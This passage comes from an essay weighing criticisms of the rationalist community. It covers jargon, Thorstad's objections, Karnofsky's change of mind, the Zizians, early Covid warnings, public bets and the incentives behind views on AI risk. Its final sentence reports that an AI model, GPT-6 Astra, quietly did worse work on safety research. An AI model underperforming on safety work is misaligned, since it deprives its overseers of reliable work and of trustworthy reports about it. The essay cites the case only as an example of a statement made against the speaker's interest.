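The community's private vocabulary makes it harder to notice what outsiders already know. Rationalists warn one another about the "typical mind fallacy", which is assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. Psychologists have studied something very similar since the 1970s as the false consensus effect. In 1989 Robyn Dawes pointed out that the effect is often not a fallacy, because someone who knows nothing else about a group can reasonably treat their own opinion as a sample of one. A reader who searches only for the rationalist term could easily miss this work. Every field has jargon, and new terms are sometimes useful, but most fields also have referees who check whether an author has read the earlier research.

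David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued at length on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, that rationalists and effective altruists give blog posts and unrefereed reports the weight academics would reserve for published research, and that they often rely on writers with no training in the subject. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he questions the evidence for the hypothesis that self-improving machines will get smarter at an accelerating rate for a long time. He responds that good ideas usually become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He argues that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration therefore needs strong evidence, and that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis supply very little.

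METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, though it doesn't show how long an acceleration can last. One answer to his complaint about standards is that academic journals can take years to publish a paper, by which time a claim about AI may be out of date. Another is that Open Philanthropy paid outside reviewers to criticise Carlsmith's report and published their reviews, which is more scrutiny than many journal articles get. But this kind of review is voluntary, and most influential posts haven't had it.

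### Karnofsky changes his mind

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, on LessWrong itself. He had considered whether GiveWell should recommend the institute to donors and decided it should not. He thought its story about AI depended on more assumptions than its supporters realised, and that they had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool, such as a map application, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

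Karnofsky also questioned the institute's confidence in its own rationality. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people, but he found few achievements to support this and few endorsements from impressive outsiders. He also thought the institute had avoided work that would have shown it whether it was on the right track.

LessWrong's readers rated Karnofsky's post among the highest on the site. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, said that some of the objections were correct, especially those about its past management, and that the institute had failed to answer the rest clearly in writing. A community that punished dissent would have responded differently. But Karnofsky was a respected outsider who might direct large donations, and a newcomer with the same complaints might have had a cooler reception.

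By 2016 Karnofsky had come to agree with MIRI that the danger was important. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he explained that he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, which might include the difference between tools and agents, and hadn't bothered to state them. As he got to know the experts, he concluded that they had no such reasons. That year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, while stating serious reservations about its research.

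His experience weakens the common argument that experts' silence counts against the rationalists' claims, because silence is evidence against a claim only if the experts have examined it. His point about tools has also held up badly, since companies now build agents as fast as they can. But his criticism of the institute's belief in its superior rationality doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, and he doesn't answer it in his later writing. A critic could add that he changed his mind while getting to know many more people who were worried about AI. He has since gone to work for Anthropic.

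### Arguments with terrible conclusions

Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on an argument they can't refute even when its conclusion is strange. This has led many of them to give large sums to charity. Ozy Brennan's 2025 essay on the community's splinter groups describes how the same habit can do harm. The worst case is the Zizians, a small group whose members police have linked to six deaths. They took an idea from decision theory, that a person who never gives in to threats will receive fewer of them, and used it to justify escalating conflicts whatever the consequences.

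Most people have a crude defence against such reasoning. If an argument concludes that they should do something monstrous, they assume that one of its steps is wrong, even if they can't say which. This is sound probabilistic reasoning, because long arguments often contain a mistake, and many people in history have been wrongly sure that violence was necessary. Brennan also points to isolation, since people who might have objected were no longer there.

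The Zizians were a handful of people among many thousands of rationalists, and other rationalists published warnings about them years before the killings, so they are poor evidence about rationalists in general. They are better evidence that someone can know the theory of good reasoning and still reach a dreadful conclusion, and that refusing to follow an argument can be the more rational choice.

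### Early alarms and public bets

Rationalists can point to a success in early 2020. In late February, about two weeks before the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic, Jacob Falkovich's essay *Seeing the Smoke* urged readers to prepare. He compared the public to the subjects of an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Of the subjects who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Other rationalists collected practical advice on LessWrong. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, made a large profit on options that would pay if share prices fell.

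Being willing to look foolish helped here, and so did arithmetic, since a disease whose cases double every few days soon becomes common. A fair test would also count false alarms, because people who worry about disasters will usually be early when one arrives. Stocking a cupboard is cheap enough to be sensible even if most alarms are false.

They were early about AI too. When Yudkowsky began writing about the danger, hardly any AI researchers discussed it. In 2023 hundreds of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows that the subject deserved attention long before it got any. It is weaker support for Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, which most of the signatories don't share. Their agreement also isn't wholly independent of the rationalist community. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*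 (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay, notes that the community's alumni now work throughout the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them.

Some rationalists also make their errors unusually easy to find. Alexander published probabilities for dozens of events each year and then graded himself. Econlib (2017), an economics site, praised him for plotting his stated probabilities against how often he was right, although one of its readers suggested he was just learning to make fewer predictions. The *AI 2027* forecasters paid critics who found errors in their model.

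In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would destroy humanity by 2030. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, since nobody could collect after an extinction, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives. But these are also the terms of a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which a person might accept without expecting any catastrophe. Such a bet is therefore better evidence of someone's willingness to be embarrassed than of the probability of extinction.

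LessWrong has published much of the best criticism of rationalist ideas, including Ngo's attack on strong Bayesianism and Thornley's on coherence theorems. Since 2022 its readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is worthwhile and whether they agree with it, so they can reward an objection they think is mistaken. Most political movements handle criticism less well. Critics would answer that many such objections come from people who already accept that AI is very dangerous, and that a forum can welcome disagreement about the details while its readers rarely meet an able person who doesn't accept this at all.

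### What a belief's origin can show

If the critics are right that rationalists would worry about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their worry is no evidence either way. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer learned this from parents and teachers who had never read a study, and it is still true. Sempere's colleague makes the same point with evolution, whose defenders also built up a large stock of ready answers to creationists.

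Readers can ignore who made an argument if they can check it themselves. Who made it matters more when a step rests on someone's sense of what is plausible, such as whether a 40% or a 50% chance is more reasonable. Readers who can't check such a step have to trust that person's judgement, so it is fair to ask how the person was chosen. Sempere applies his doubts to steps like these, which lowers his estimate of the chance of doom to roughly 10%. He says this differs little from higher estimates for most practical purposes.

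The same questions apply to AI companies. Their employees chose to build the technology, many own shares whose value depends on its success, and those who come to think the work is indefensible tend to leave. Outsiders should therefore discount their assurances about safety. Some people suspect the opposite bias, that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the products are. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan reports that Coxon gave up shares he would have received two months later. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than one in ten. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, called the episode a psychological operation. Giving up the shares makes it unlikely that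 Coxon was advertising, but it doesn't show that he was right.

Sceptics also have incentives to believe what they do. The founders of Mechanize want to automate work, and a scholar known for doubting AI would find it awkward to announce a change of mind. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, since they would lose their grants if the danger disappeared. Statements against the speaker's own interests are the most useful to anyone who can't judge the technical arguments. OpenAI had no commercial reason to announce that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse work on safety research, so its report deserves more trust than a claim that the model had behaved perfectly.
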